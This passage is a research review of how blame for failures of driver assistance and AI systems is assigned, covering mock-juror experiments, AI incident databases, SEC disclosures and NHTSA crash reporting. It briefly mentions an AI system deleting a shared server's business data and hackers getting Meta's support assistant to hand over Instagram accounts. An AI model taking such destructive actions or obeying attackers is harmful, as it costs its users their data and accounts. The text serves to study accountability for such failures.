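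Longer experience may help drivers understand some of a system's limitations but not others. In a 2013 experiment that Singer and Jenness review, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that did not exist. After three trips in a simulator over six weeks, the groups' beliefs had become more accurate. People whose description had left out problems lost trust in the system and ended up trusting it least, so exaggeration may eventually hurt the seller. A later study followed 15 drivers on real roads for two months. They tended to forget limitations that they had learned about in training but never encountered. Experience therefore does little to prepare drivers for rare failures, which they are unlikely to encounter.

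### Why a mistake encouraged by marketing isn't only the user's

A driver who takes their hands off the wheel because of a product's name has made a mistake, but the seller chose the name. The insurance institute's survey gives some idea of how much that choice matters. The interviewers assigned names at random, so people who heard "Autopilot" should have been no more careless on average than people who heard "Super Cruise". Out of every 100 who heard "Autopilot", 48 thought they could safely let go of the wheel. No more than about 33 would have thought so under any of the other names. The name therefore accounts for at least 15 of the 48, or nearly a third of those who held the mistaken belief.

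The remaining two-thirds would probably have been wrong under another name too. After a crash, a court would want to know which group the driver belonged to, and the survey cannot establish that. It can show that a name makes a mistake more common, which makes the name a contributing cause. To show that the name was a but-for cause of one crash, a lawyer would need evidence about that driver, such as what they had read or what they had told friends about the car.

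A German simulator experiment, which Singer and Jenness describe, provides some evidence that drivers' beliefs about automation can affect whether they crash. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave drivers introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated car. Drivers who read the trust-promoting material looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly to a safety-critical handover and were more likely to crash. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, which lets the driver stop watching until it asks for help, so some of the extra inattention was legitimate. The slower reactions and extra crashes are still the harm that critics of names like Autopilot expect.

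Sellers were warned of this in 2017, when the US National Transportation Safety Board listed overreliance on Autopilot as a factor in a fatal crash and one of its members, Christopher Hart, wrote that drivers might conclude from the name that they needn't pay attention. When a company records a later crash as use error (a failure arising from how a person used the product), the record may accurately describe what the driver did but omit the reason the driver did it.

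### When the driver and the car both err

Observers, however, may not care why a driver failed to step in. In a crash with driver assistance, typically the software misses something and the driver doesn't intervene. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes of this kind, in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary and a secondary driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

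A company whose software failed therefore benefits if the driver also made a mistake. Awad and colleagues expected the public to react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and warned that safety standards would suffer if juries set them case by case.

A driver can also fail to step in because nobody could have done so in time. Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*. People who have been supervising a machine are slow to take over from it, and participants recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid the crash. They still blamed the driver more than the vehicle or its manufacturer. This supports Elish's account of the moral crumple zone better than her own case histories do, since the experimenters controlled what the driver could have done. It also suggests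 that people may blame the driver even when they know how hard supervision is, so a company doesn't have to hide the difficulty.

Other results point the opposite way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. But Franklin's participants compared a machine with a human who was driving, whereas in a driver assistance crash people judge a machine alongside a human who was supposed to be watching it. A fully driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to share the blame, so its operator should expect the less favourable reaction that Franklin found.

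### When using a machine protects the person who chose it

A manager who gives a task to an AI system hands it over, whereas a driver stays at the controls. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on delegation with 149 subjects. Decision-makers could pass a task that affected someone else to a person or a machine. Others treated them more leniently when a machine failed at the task than when a person did. Feier and colleagues concluded that the availability of machines could encourage people to delegate sensitive decisions.

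People can hold a machine partly responsible without believing it has a mind. *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared a driver who had an AI-powered warning system with one who had an ordinary mechanical one. Participants regarded both systems as mere tools, yet they judged that the AI system, unlike the mechanical one, shared responsibility with the driver. They also gave the AI more credit when an accident was avoided than blame when it was not. If that holds more widely, calling a product AI brings its maker more praise for successes than blame for failures.

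The effect may reach the people who are supposed to check a machine's work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave finance and personnel managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Their paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, is a preliminary draft from Boston University and the research arm of the consultancy BCG. Every manager received the same documents, but the researchers told some that they had used an AI tool to write them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Each manager then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leadership and the AI system.

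Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee had no detectable effect on any main outcome. But it did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, who made up 23% of the initial survey. When the AI was called an employee, these managers assigned about 9 points less accountability to themselves and about 8 more to the AI than managers who thought they had used a tool. They also scored 7 points lower on finding errors, from a base of 44, and were 22 points more likely to ask for someone else to review the work.

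The effect appeared only in a subgroup, which is a reason for some caution. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers reviewing his documents did not find fewer errors, so length of service probably isn't the whole explanation.

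Fortune (2026) reported a broader claim by Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, that people who worked with humanlike AI tools were in effect becoming lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. The experiment supports this for managers whose organisations had already put AI on the chart, but it found little evidence of any change among the other managers, who were the majority.

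*Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 study from the Wharton business school in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible for failures as companies give AI more autonomy. If nobody settles this in advance, whoever explains a failure first has more room to choose whom to blame.

People who blame a manager less do not necessarily blame the developer less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima et al., 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, in which people blamed designers and users more when they judged an algorithm's decision to be harmful or unfair. Those judgments hardly affected how much they blamed the AI system, which depended on whether they thought it was appropriate to blame a machine at all. In separate work on compensation, Lima and colleagues found that people held both developers and users responsible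 but expected developers to pay more.

### Where mock jurors moved the machine's share

An AI system cannot pay damages, so in court any blame that people put on it has to go somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where it goes in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to act as a juror in two of four cases:

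- A fraudster faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from the TikTok videos of one of the victims.
- A man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had obtained from an AI system.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it.
- An AI system deleted business data from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

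The last case resembles the PocketOS deletion, including the missing backups. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Participants faulted the AI more often in the two cases written so that the deployer had helped to cause the harm (37% of judgments about the deleted data and 40% about the manuscript) than in the other two (16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet).

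One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately, because the deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Describing an AI as rogue invites this reasoning. Another participant gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it to. Both blamed the AI, but only the first treated it as independent of the company. How much participants blamed the AI in the cases was at most weakly related to how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used every day, as measured by how much planning, self-control, pleasure or pain they attributed to them (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero).

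When they had to remove the AI's share, participants often gave some of it to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. How often depends on what counts as a leak. Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first round and then went different ways:

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
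| Participant A, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Participant B, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Participant C, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

One measure supposes that the deployer should take over all of the machine's fault, much as an employer takes on the liability of an employee. If the AI began with a share *a* and the deployer's own share rises by *d*, then

leakage = *a* − *d*

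By this measure, no blame leaked in A (15 − 15), 8 points leaked in B (15 − 7) and 25 points leaked in C (15 + 10, because the deployer's share fell). Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

The other measure allows people to scale up their original answers. A party that began with a share *s* should end with 100 × *s* / (100 − *a*), which gives the victim about 12%, the deployer 47% and the user 41%. American courts and statutes usually reassign the share of someone who can't pay in this way. B matches these shares, so it no longer counts as a leak. C still does, because the victim and the user both ended up with more than their scaled shares. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). The total leaves out two judgments in which the AI began with all of the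 fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up.

The 27% is the better estimate of how often people actively turned against the user or the victim. The 73% includes everyone who, like B, kept the blame on the remaining parties in the same proportions, and it counts as leakage only if one thinks the deployer should answer for everything its system does. That is a view about what the law should be, though there is a good case for it. Even the 27% may be somewhat high, because people rarely give the same numbers when they answer a question twice, and the experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list.

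The difference affects how much the victim recovers. If the author had lost $100,000 and the court applied comparative fault, the author would recover $90,000 under A's verdict and $75,000 under C's. If each defendant paid only its own share, the deployer would owe $55,000 under A and $30,000 under C. A company gains when people blame its system and then, on learning that the system can't pay, don't shift the system's whole share to the company.

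In a final round, the researchers explained how the law would turn the percentages into money, and a calculator on the screen updated the sums as participants typed. Some participants worked under rules with a threshold, such as one under which a deployer with at least 51% of the fault might have to pay all of the victim's recoverable damages. These participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among people who didn't know of any threshold. Across the four rules combined, answers shifted by 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour, which was small but statistically significant.

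None of the participants who did cross a threshold mentioned the money in their reasons. One raised the deployer's share of the fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, and explained this by assuming that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case did not say. Another reduced a victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve a right to compensation, and gave almost word for word the same explanation as before. These participants had nothing to gain, yet their findings of fact seem to have moved towards an outcome they wanted. A company with millions at stake could do the same, and its managers might not notice.

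Real juries deliberate, hear lawyers for both sides and never see "AI system" listed on the verdict form. Seeing it listed in the first round may have prompted some participants to blame the AI when they would not have thought of it themselves. But the public hears companies, reporters and politicians name the AI as the cause, so the first round may reasonably approximate how people react to news of a failure before any trial.

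### Why people blame the driver and excuse the delegator

The path model of blame, developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, helps to reconcile these findings. In this model, people judging an unintended harm ask whether someone caused it, had an obligation to prevent it, and could have prevented it. A driver supervising a car has an obvious obligation and seems able to meet it by braking, while a manager who delegated a task last week has a vaguer obligation and no comparable way to intervene. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model predicted fairly well which party their participants would blame more. Among pairs in which both parties had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of these factors received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with the 58% expected if the same shares had been assigned at random.

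The model doesn't explain why Beckers's participants mainly blamed the driver even though they realised the driver was less able to prevent the crash. People may give more weight to a formal duty than to the ability to carry it out. If so, contracts and manuals that make the user responsible for supervising not only protect the company in court but also give ordinary observers a reason to blame the user, even one who had little chance of supervising effectively.

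The studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different things: whether participants called the AI's behaviour wrong, whether they punished the person who delegated to it, and who they said should pay. Lima's participants, for example, wanted developers to pay more even though they also held users responsible. The results also depend on what the machine is compared with. Feier and colleagues found that a machine protected the delegator better than a human subordinate did, which does not mean the delegator escaped blame altogether.

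Companies in different positions can therefore expect different reactions. Observers side with the provider of a driver assistance system when it blames the driver. A deployer that let an AI agent run unsupervised has no human operator to blame, but people may judge it less harshly if it says the agent failed than if it says an employee did. Neither company can fully rely on these reactions. In earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, although they were also suspicious of the injured people.

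### Linking the advertisement to the blame

None of these experiments tests whether changing an advertisement changes whom people blame for the same failure. Teoh varied names, as did Singer and Jenness, but neither study asked about blame. Awad, Beckers and Nguyen measured blame without varying what the company had promised. Wiles and colleagues come closest. They changed how they described an AI system and measured accountability, but their managers were judging their own work, and no company had advertised anything to them.

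These experiments also don't compare a statement that blames the company's AI with one that accepts fault for the same incident, and neither does the airline chatbot experiment by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues.

The existing results suggest opposite predictions about how advertising affects blame. An advertisement that promises automation might make the user's mistake look reasonable and shift blame to the company. The mock juror who invented an assurance from the deployer, and then assigned the deployer most of the fault, evidently reasoned this way. But Beckers's participants blamed drivers even though they knew the drivers had a good excuse. An advertisement that makes a system sound independent might also encourage people to blame the machine, and some of that blame would then shift to the user.

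Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could show mock jurors the same crash and log, vary the advertisement and the company's explanation independently, and ask jurors to assign percentages of fault to everyone involved except the AI. If the advertisement raised the company's share only when the company admitted fault, blaming the user would be an effective way to avoid blame for an exaggerated claim. If it did so regardless of the explanation, marketing would limit how far the company could shift blame.

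## What incident databases and securities filings record

Experiments can show how people react to a company's explanation of a failure, but not how often companies give one. Databases of AI incidents help with that, as do the reports that companies listed in the United States must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both show that companies rarely report their own AI failures, but they can seldom show that the causes companies do name are wrong.

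### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where specialist teams investigate crashes and publish what they find, but it has no investigators. As Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights*, anyone can submit a news article or other public report through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. Most submitters do this once, while a handful, mainly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports. One prolific submitter described to the researchers ending the search for articles about an incident when new ones add nothing interesting or time runs out.

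The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports from around the world as they appear, and includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. Because all three depend on the press, they overrepresent surprising or controversial failures relative to obscure ones and omit faults that companies fix quietly.

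Relying on news also affects what the databases record about causes. Early articles often repeat the company's own explanation, and later findings reach the databases only if someone writes about them and someone else submits the article.

The press sometimes blames the company. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in one group of incidents, several of which involved emergency vehicles. In those cases, journalists tended to blame Tesla instead of the driver, contrary to what the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. One journalist asked why Tesla was allowed to offer a system it admitted was an unfinished beta.

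Even the parties named in an incident record depend on editors' conventions. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of corporate disclosure, notes this listing but counts only Meta, whose system the hackers had exploited.

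### Why outsiders seldom know the cause

According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), most reports in the AI Incident Database contain only core details, and few people use the optional classifications, which include causes. One reason is that causes are hard to classify from outside. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) states that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident and proposes a way to infer the cause.

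An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always make clear. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. Experts use these to judge which technology the system probably relied on, and they infer what probably went wrong from earlier failures of similar systems. They mark each label "known" or "potential".

By the time of the paper, annotators had covered 41 incidents, giving each an average of 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for causes. They had marked 51% of all labels as only potential. If every goal was known, about 61% of the labels for methods and causes were only potential.

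An inferred cause describes what systems of that kind tend to get wrong. It can help engineers building something similar, but it can't be used to refute a company's claim that this failure was different. The labels also cover only technical causes, such as biased training data, and exclude others, such as a misleading advertisement or an inattentive supervisor, though Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives.

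*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by cause, responsible party and who disclosed them, among other things. Knowing who disclosed an incident helps readers judge how independent the account is, but where the company supplied the only account, the researchers can classify only what it chose to say.

Automation can make this worse. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses from 9,705 entries in the three databases, with one news article for each entry. They checked 375 of the extracted statements and found that 50 were not faithful to the article, mostly because the model had dropped hedging or attribution. This hardly matters for a list of product fixes, but a record of blame that omits "the company said" presents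 the company's claim as fact.

### How companies respond

Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, only 48 of its 962 incidents had a tagged response. Even that count was too high, because only five of the 163 tagged reports met the database's own definition of an official response. The others recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or a company's replies to a journalist or regulator. No company seemed to have submitted a response itself.

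Those remarks are the database's closest evidence about blame, and Richards and colleagues report that the speakers often blamed a third party or the user. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said that a supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. In another case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The developer may have been right, because the error rate doesn't show whether better tailoring would have prevented the errors.

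The official statements included Microsoft's about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and Google's about historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler. In every case the company could hardly deny the failure, and no company explained what it had learned.

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party is not associated with better accountability. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response. But in the anonymous cases, parents, schools and lawmakers responded, so the comparison reflects public pressure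 more than companies' candour. Because the conclusion is based on 48 incidents from an unrepresentative database, it shows only that there is no obvious link, and a weak one could still exist.

A company's response may depend more on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after the Tay chatbot incident, but it opened an official investigation within a month of a later incident that harmed an organisation. These are only two cases, and expectations changed in the seven years between them, but they fit the idea that companies answer to people who can impose costs on them.

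Popchanovska and colleagues found denial or avoidance in 3.3–4.4% of the entries they classified, depending on the database. They think this is an undercount, because a company's silence rarely produces a news story. The figure also doesn't measure how often companies blame users, because the category combines refusals to act, long delays and rejections of responsibility. It excludes companies that dispute technical claims while fixing the problem. Railway, which blamed a customer's AI and repaired its own API within days, might have been excluded for this reason.

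### What listed companies tell investors

Companies write their own securities filings and can be held legally liable for misstatements in them. A company registered with the SEC must disclose its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The SEC has no separate rule for AI incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether harms from AI reach these filings. They combined the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed a system involved in at least one incident. They excluded most incidents because no company involved files with the SEC. OpenAI, for example, is private, although it has more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The remaining 1,901 incidents each involved a company that had filed both before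 and after the incident.

The researchers had a language model assign incidents and filing passages to 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. They counted an incident as disclosed beforehand if the filings in force when it began mentioned its type of risk. They counted it as disclosed afterwards if the next regular filing mentioned that type of risk, or if the company reported the incident in a current filing, which announces particular events.

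| | Risk type disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet disclosed both before and after the incident. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet never mentioned in its filings.

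This test is generous because a company can pass it without mentioning the incident. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering claims its Bing chatbot later made up. Companies rarely pass stricter tests. They reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), and in 23 cases (1.2%) they revised an existing warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved.

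Disclosure also depended on the kind of harm and the company's role. Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security attacks, compared with 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies that provided a system without deploying it had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed one.

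Coverage in securities filings has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies do not seem to have added these disclosures in response to their own failures. Companies began disclosing a type of risk 972 times, and only 6% of those disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Nearly all 972 came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies began writing about AI risk at the same time.

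### How far to trust the match

A human coder agreed closely with the model on 100 incidents and on 100 filing passages (kappa scores of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Two models reread 94 incidents that the study had counted as disclosed both before and after. Each judged that in 89 of them the matched passage described the harm that had occurred.

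When a company discloses many risks, some will match its later incidents by chance. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had already disclosed the relevant risk type for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. Chance might therefore explain much of the prior disclosure of system failures, but not why prior disclosure of social system harms was so rare.

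The 2% figure depends more on how harms are classified than the 50% figure does. When the researchers replaced the 24 types with seven broad domains, the share of all incidents that companies never disclosed fell only from 50% to 42%, but for social system harms it fell from 98% to 58%. Under the broad domains, a warning about an inaccurate chatbot also counts as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem. The narrow types are better for this purpose because those two harms are plainly different, but the size of the gap depends partly on the choice of categories.

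### Whose losses count

Financial materiality requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. Its defenders argue that serious harm to other people eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company. Double materiality would also require companies to disclose harm to the people their activities affect, even if that harm never costs the company anything.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results show where financial materiality falls short. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue, so the harm becomes a risk to the company. Disinformation harms the public at large, and usually no one in particular has a claim. Even when companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. For 365 of 951 incidents, they named nobody else as harmed in the relevant passages. The researchers suggest either adopting double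 materiality or having public authorities impose fines that make such harms expensive.

Some of their results fit this argument badly. Companies never disclosed the risk type for 42% of fraud incidents, although fraud should be a risk to the platforms that host it. American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, which may explain the omissions. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, though many of these failures harmed the companies too. A single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so they can't tell a harmless omission from a hidden loss. They don't treat any of the omissions as illegal.

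The law may also encourage vagueness. Under the main anti-fraud rule, investors cannot sue over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened, and the SEC has settled such charges with Facebook and other companies. A company worried about investor lawsuits can therefore be safer leaving an incident out than disclosing only part of it.

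### When an incident does reach the filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, searched company filings for mentions of specific AI incidents, not just the type of risk involved. They took 307 entries from the AI Incident Database involving 21 listed companies and checked each company's main filings for the 12 months after the incident. Companies specifically identified four incidents and mentioned three more only through a related lawsuit or investigation, for a total of seven (2.3%).

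General warnings were common. For 278 incidents, the filings mentioned the class of technology or the class of harm involved, but they mentioned both for only 84 of those. To check for missed disclosures, the researchers read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents and found none.

Most of the seven disclosed incidents had already affected the company's accounts or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to help buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless taxi subsidiary. Companies specifically disclosed none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI had made an error. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that this does not show unlawful concealment. An incident may have been immaterial, or the company may have discussed it on its website or in a call with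 investors, which the study did not cover.

Their rate of specific disclosure (1.3%) is close to the 1.7% that Allmendinger and colleagues found for self-reporting. The agreement is reassuring about the methods, but both studies draw on the AI Incident Database and so share its gaps.

Investors' reactions may give companies a reason to prefer general warnings to explanations of particular failures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Tianqi Jiang and others that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the AI risk involved. But eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in Allmendinger's data, and one incident would hardly move the shares of companies that size, with or without a warning. The losses may be much greater at other companies. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect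 banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) estimated an average short-term loss of 21% relative to expected returns, but they studied only five American firms, so one very bad case could account for much of it.

### Silence is not false blame

A company that reports nothing has made no attribution that could be biased. Testing for bias would mean comparing the causes that companies named with independent evidence, but Allmendinger and colleagues recorded the type of harm, who suffered it, where it arose and which company was involved, not the causes.

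Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, far more than Alphabet (44%) or Meta (41%). In its annual report of February 2021, for example, Tesla said that its vehicles had been in accidents involving death or injury and that it expected more. Investors can learn from this that crashes happen, but not whether Tesla thinks its software or its drivers cause them, let alone whether Tesla is right.

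Silence can still distort the record as a whole. Suppose a company has 100 failures, half caused by its product and half by users. It truthfully states the cause of 40 of the failures that users caused but only 10 of those that its product caused. Users would then account for 80% of the failures it explained. To detect this, a researcher would need to know what caused the other 50, and the databases rarely contain that information.

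Incident records contain more when official investigators have examined an incident. Richards and colleagues point to a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae used regulators' detailed published reports and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, including technical, organisational and cultural ones. Anyone can compare such a list with a company's explanation to see what the company left out.

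## What legally required crash and medical device reports show

Companies seldom disclose their AI failures voluntarily, but American law requires them to report some kinds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, requires reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. These reports include some failures that newspapers never linked to automation. But companies write most of what the reports contain, and carmakers can keep much of it from the public.

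### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. It currently binds 106 named carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, and it places no duty on drivers. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version in force since 16 June 2025, covers driver assistance and also automated driving systems, which do all of the driving at least some of the time (Levels 3 to 5). A company must report a crash on a public road within five calendar days of learning of it if the crash meets two conditions:

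- The system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.
- Someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if any vehicle needed towing.

Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. These include crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, and crashes with less damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

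Suppose a car hits a parked van. Nobody needs hospital treatment and no airbag deploys, but a truck tows the van away. A driverless taxi company would have to report this crash within five days, while the maker of a car using driver assistance would not have to report it.

Companies must report a crash regardless of who was at fault. A vehicle can count as involved without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system had handed control back to the driver a moment earlier.

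The duty to report begins when the company has "notice", which includes unverified allegations, lawsuits and press reports. A company that fails to report on time, fully and truthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the 2025 amendment removed

Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) gives the reasons for extending the one-day deadline to five days. The old deadline required staff to be available on weekends and holidays, but the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash.

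Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to report a driver assistance crash whose only serious result was a towed vehicle, or a minor crash in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. In its 2025 statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised these exclusions and the lack of any real attempt to tackle underreporting.

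The exclusions make it harder to compare crash reports from before and after June 2025. A fall in reports may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. A driver who hits a stationary car is usually at fault, so leaving out minor crashes of this kind raises the proportion of reported crashes in which the automated vehicle may have been to blame, even if the crashes themselves have not changed.

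Another change removed some evidence about bias. Previously, a vehicle's maker and the developer of its software might both have to report the same crash. Now one report is enough unless the other company has materially different information, and that company largely decides for itself whether it does. NHTSA found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, which is a reasonable judgment for its purpose of finding defects. But comparing reports of the same crash from two companies with different interests is close to the best way to tell honest mistakes from strategic ones.

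NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, seeks approval to keep collecting the reports for another three years without changing the order, and mentions plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency declined to add independent verification, which it said would delay the reports and increase the burden on companies. It also set aside a comment about misleading marketing as outside the proceeding's scope, although it uses the crash data to judge whether carmakers have designed for foreseeable misuse. The reports therefore aren't designed to record what a driver had been told about the car.

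### What Tesla hides and others publish

Each report includes a narrative in which the company describes the crash in its own words. A company would mention a distracted driver or a sensor that missed something here. Companies may claim three fields as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions the system was designed for.

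To claim confidentiality for a narrative, the company ticks a box, brackets the words it wants to hide and sends the agency a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA asks companies to keep such claims narrow. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where it publishes the data, the agency keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules on a properly filed request. The public therefore can't read the bracketed words unless the chief counsel rejects the request, though NHTSA sees the full text.

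Companies differ widely in how they use this option. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation for the electric vehicle site Electrek, Lambert (2026) calculated that Tesla had filed about 85% of all driver assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. Some narratives could contain real trade secrets, but it is hard to see why nearly all of Tesla's would when its competitors' rarely do. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

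Tesla's reports still contain enough information to identify some of the crashes. Electrek converts the recorded time to local time and searches local news for a fatal crash with the same city, vehicle and hour. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two matches from October 2025. In both crashes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance had been engaged and listed the car's speed as zero.

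Local news had covered the fatal crashes in Electrek's investigation as ordinary accidents. An incident database that depends on the press would have missed them or recorded them without mentioning automation. The mandatory reports showed that automation was involved, even though most of their text was blacked out.

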